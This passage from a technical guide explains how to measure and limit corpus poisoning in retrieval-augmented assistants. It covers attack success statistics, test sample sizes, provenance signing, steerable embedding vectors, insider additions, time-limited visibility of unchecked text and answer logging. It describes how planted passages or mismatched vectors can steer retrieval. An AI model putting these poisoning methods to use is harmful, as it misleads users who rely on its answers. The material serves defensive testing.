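For the archive, entry is the main reason the result is both small and uncertain. Moving entry through its range changes the result a hundredfold, so better measurements of retrieval or adoption would hardly matter. For the web assistant, retrieval is the most uncertain term and changes the result fiftyfold across its range. The top of that range is close to the 22% of real users' questions for which planted text reached the agent in the simulated attack on research agents. The low end of the web assistant's adoption range is also close to the rates in that experiment.

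An average can hide how harm is spread over time. If each system answers 10,000 questions a year on this topic, the web assistant misleads about 240 users every year. The archive misleads about one user a year on average, but in most years it misleads nobody, and about once a century it misleads 100 users in four days.

The archive's exposure depends as much on the four days it takes to notice a false document as on the hundred years between such documents. If nobody noticed the false document for a full year, the archive's entry term would rise from 0.01% to 1%, and about 0.9% of answers would be misled, which is more than a third of the web assistant's rate. A developer who can't make false documents rarer may still be able to reduce exposure by finding them sooner.

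Public incident counts are little help in estimating entry. OWASP compared its members' votes with a set of 7,714 recorded incidents. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection came first in the ranking but would have missed the top ten on incidents alone. OWASP attributes this to companies working hard to stop these attacks, so that few successful ones reach a public database. That is plausible, but the count would also be low if few people had tried. Misinformation ranked much higher by incidents than by votes.

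Retrieval is easier to measure because a developer doesn't have to generate or judge any answers. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measures it this way while varying how much the attacker knows about the question. A help desk could plant one set of texts written by someone who has seen the exact question and another by someone who knows only that customers ask about refunds. The second test better reflects how scammers work.

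### How many questions to ask

Suppose a developer runs 100 attacked questions through the system and none succeeds. The measured attack success rate (ASR) is 0%, but the true rate could still be a few percent. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to put limits on a proportion, has a simple upper end when there are no successes:

upper limit = z² / (n + z²), with z = 1.96

For n = 100, this is 3.84/103.84, or about 3.7%. If 10,000 users asked such questions while poison was in the corpus, a system with a perfect test score could mislead up to about 370 of them.

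A developer can claim that the attack success rate is under 1% only if the upper limit of its confidence interval is below 1%. The number of questions needed to show this depends on how many attacks succeed.

| Successful attacks in the test | Questions needed to support "under 1%" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 381 |
| 1 | 563 |
| 2 | 726 |
| 5 | 1,166 |

A developer who cares only about the upper limit can use a one-sided 95% limit instead, which requires 299 questions with no successes. Either way, the developer should set the number of questions in advance, because adding questions until the result looks good will produce a limit that is too low.

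Published tests are usually smaller than this. In Kumar and Sahaym's survey of 21 defense evaluations, 11 used exactly 100 target questions per dataset and two used 50. Only three clearly had more than 380 questions in every dataset. Fifty or 100 questions are enough to show that an attack with a 90% success rate works, but most of these tests couldn't show that a defense has pushed the rate below 1%.

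The formula also assumes that the questions are independent. If ten questions about refunds all retrieve the same false review, they may succeed or fail together, so they provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Survey statisticians correct for this with

effective number of questions = n / (1 + (g − 1)ρ)

where g is the number of questions in each group and ρ is how strongly the results within a group agree, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. With 100 questions in groups of ten and ρ = 0.5, the effective number is only 18, and zero successes leave an upper limit of about 17%. The claim of "under 1%" would then take about 2,100 questions instead of 381.

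If no attack succeeds, developers can't estimate ρ from the test, so the cautious choice is to count groups instead of questions. This means testing 381 separate false claims, each with its own planted text. Asking one question 50 times doesn't replace this, although it helps catch an attack that works only occasionally.

### Choosing questions from real traffic

A developer can draw test questions at random from the system's own logs, after removing personal details, because benchmark questions about celebrities and rivers are a poor test of a help desk. The sample will then reflect how often users ask each question. It will contain few questions on rare but important topics, so the developer should also draw extra questions on topics where a false answer would do serious harm and on topics covered by only one source document.

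Single-source topics deserve their own figure because they have little correct text to compete with poison. The extra questions must not distort the overall rate, however. Suppose 80% of a help desk's traffic is about well-documented topics, where 2% of attacks succeed, and 20% is about single-source topics, where 30% succeed. These numbers are invented. If the test has equal numbers of both, the raw ASR is 16%. Weighted by traffic, it is

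0.80 × 2% + 0.20 × 30% = 7.6%

The report should include both 7.6%, the rate for the average question, and 30%, the rate an attacker could achieve by choosing a weak topic.

Exposure can vary by topic even when the number of sources stays the same. In the study by Mochizuki and Noguchi, answers about ruling parties relied more on low-barrier sources than answers about opposition parties did. A test with questions about only one group would have given the wrong figure for the other.

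The developer then plants the texts in a copy of the system, so that no customer sees them. The developer needs to ask the same questions with and without the poison, each time with the defense on and off. The planted texts shouldn't share an obvious feature that a filter could detect, and some should be written by someone who knows which defenses are in place. If the test includes a detector, the developer has to recalculate its false alarms for real traffic, where the share of poison is much smaller.

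### When to repeat the test

NIST says an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and may miss what an attacker with more time, resources or luck could do. It recommends continuing to test after release.

Changing one part of the system mainly affects one term of the estimate. A new language model or prompt changes adoption, while a new embedding model, chunk size, reranker or number of retrieved passages changes retrieval. Connecting a new source changes entry and usually retrieval too. After changing the retriever, a developer could start with the retrieval test, which takes little compute, and skip the other tests if no planted text reaches the model.

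That shortcut works only when the result is clear, because the parts interact, as Pereira and colleagues found. If a change lets more poison reach the model, the developer has to run the full test to find out how many answers are affected.

A repeat test can be smaller than the first if it uses the same questions, because the developer can compare the answers in pairs. *Utility Under Attack* (2026), which tests poisoning of an AI agent's memory, makes this comparison with an exact McNemar test. The test ignores every question whose result stayed the same. Suppose 12 attacks that succeeded against the old model fail against the new one, while 3 that failed now succeed. If the two models were equally vulnerable, a split at least this uneven would occur about 3.5% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. Showing that the new model's attack success rate is under 1% still requires the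 larger sample.

Some changes happen without the developer's involvement. A provider may update a hosted model, and the web changes daily. A company that depends on either should also repeat the test on a schedule, perhaps every month.

### Controlling what gets in

Provenance controls record where each document came from and use that record to decide whether to index it. A benchmark that inserts poisoned documents directly into the index bypasses these controls, so its score is the same with or without them.

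ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend recording where data comes from in a signed log that allows additions but no changes. They also recommend using hashes to detect tampering and having whoever makes each revision sign it. The document filter that did best in He's building-regulation tests also used hashes. It compared documents with a list of approved hashes and did not assess their content.

Such a filter can't distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine amendment, because neither is on the list. With building regulations, users most need the new amendments. The filter also covered only part of the pipeline, and every attack that still succeeded came through the graph that LightRAG builds during indexing. Text from an unapproved document can therefore reach the model even if the system never returns the document. The filter has to run before indexing as well as at retrieval.

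Some suppliers sell ready-made collections of text with the embeddings already computed. *Signed but Steerable* (2026) points out that a signature on such a collection proves who supplied the text and the vectors, but not that each vector matches its text. A supplier, or someone with the supplier's signing key, could attach a vector that makes the system retrieve a passage for unrelated questions. A developer can avoid this by recomputing the embeddings from the text.

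An insider can also pass every provenance check. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an insider with valid signing credentials made such a check no more effective than no defense. The collections in *Signed but Steerable* require several editors' signatures to change existing text, so one stolen account couldn't rewrite the refund policy. But a single key is enough to add a new passage, and one with a false deadline might serve the attacker just as well. For sensitive topics, additions should need a second signature too.

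Xu, Zhou and their team (not the authors of the survey of secure RAG) studied how long unchecked text stays searchable. In their system, new text is searchable at once, but a timer hides it if the checks haven't finished by a deadline. This guarantees that

time searchable while unchecked ≤ deadline + time needed to hide the text

When the checks fell behind, the deadline cut the median number of times the system retrieved poisoned text from 34 to 7. The timer that enforces the deadline has to run separately from the queue of checks, because a timer that waited in the same queue left text searchable for 50 times the deadline when the backlog was large. The guarantee doesn't cover poisoned text that passes the checks.

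The alternative, checking everything first, prevented all exposure of unchecked text in the same experiments but delayed clean text by 6.3 seconds instead of 3 milliseconds. That difference might matter to a news service, but a help desk could easily wait a day for a person to approve a change to the refund policy.

### Keeping records that make an attack traceable

Logs can help developers remove poison from the corpus sooner and identify whom it reached, though they don't prevent the first wrong answer. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists three things to record for each answer: the documents retrieved, the text passed to the model, and the citations in the answer. Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google sell tools that cite sources, but none offers cryptographic proof of where the documents came from. The model writes the citations, so they can't replace a log of what it received.

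The second item, the record of which passages the model was given, is the easiest to overlook. A system may retrieve 50 passages but give the model five, and only those five could have misled it. *Needle-in-RAG* uses this record to work out whether a wrong answer came from poisoned text or from the model's own error, without access to the model's parameters.

Each passage also needs a recorded history. Xu, Zhou and their team store its document, source, version and import batch, along with the version of the embedding model. If a supplier's account turns out to be compromised, the operator can hide everything that came from that supplier at once instead of rebuilding the index. The operator also has to keep the list of hidden items, because restoring an old backup could bring the poisoned passages back. The help desk could then use the answer logs to find every customer who was told "90 days"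 and correct the mistake.

The survey by Xu and colleagues includes four papers on such controls, two on what enters a corpus and two on tracing bad answers to their source.

A company can test its own controls with a drill. An authorized tester submits harmless marked text, such as a note about a product that doesn't exist, through each route in the inventory. The tester records whether the text becomes searchable, who notices it and how long that takes. The drill measures how often an attempt gets in and how long the text stays, but not how many attempts real attackers will make. Its samples are also small, so if 20 attempts through the ticket system all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 16%.
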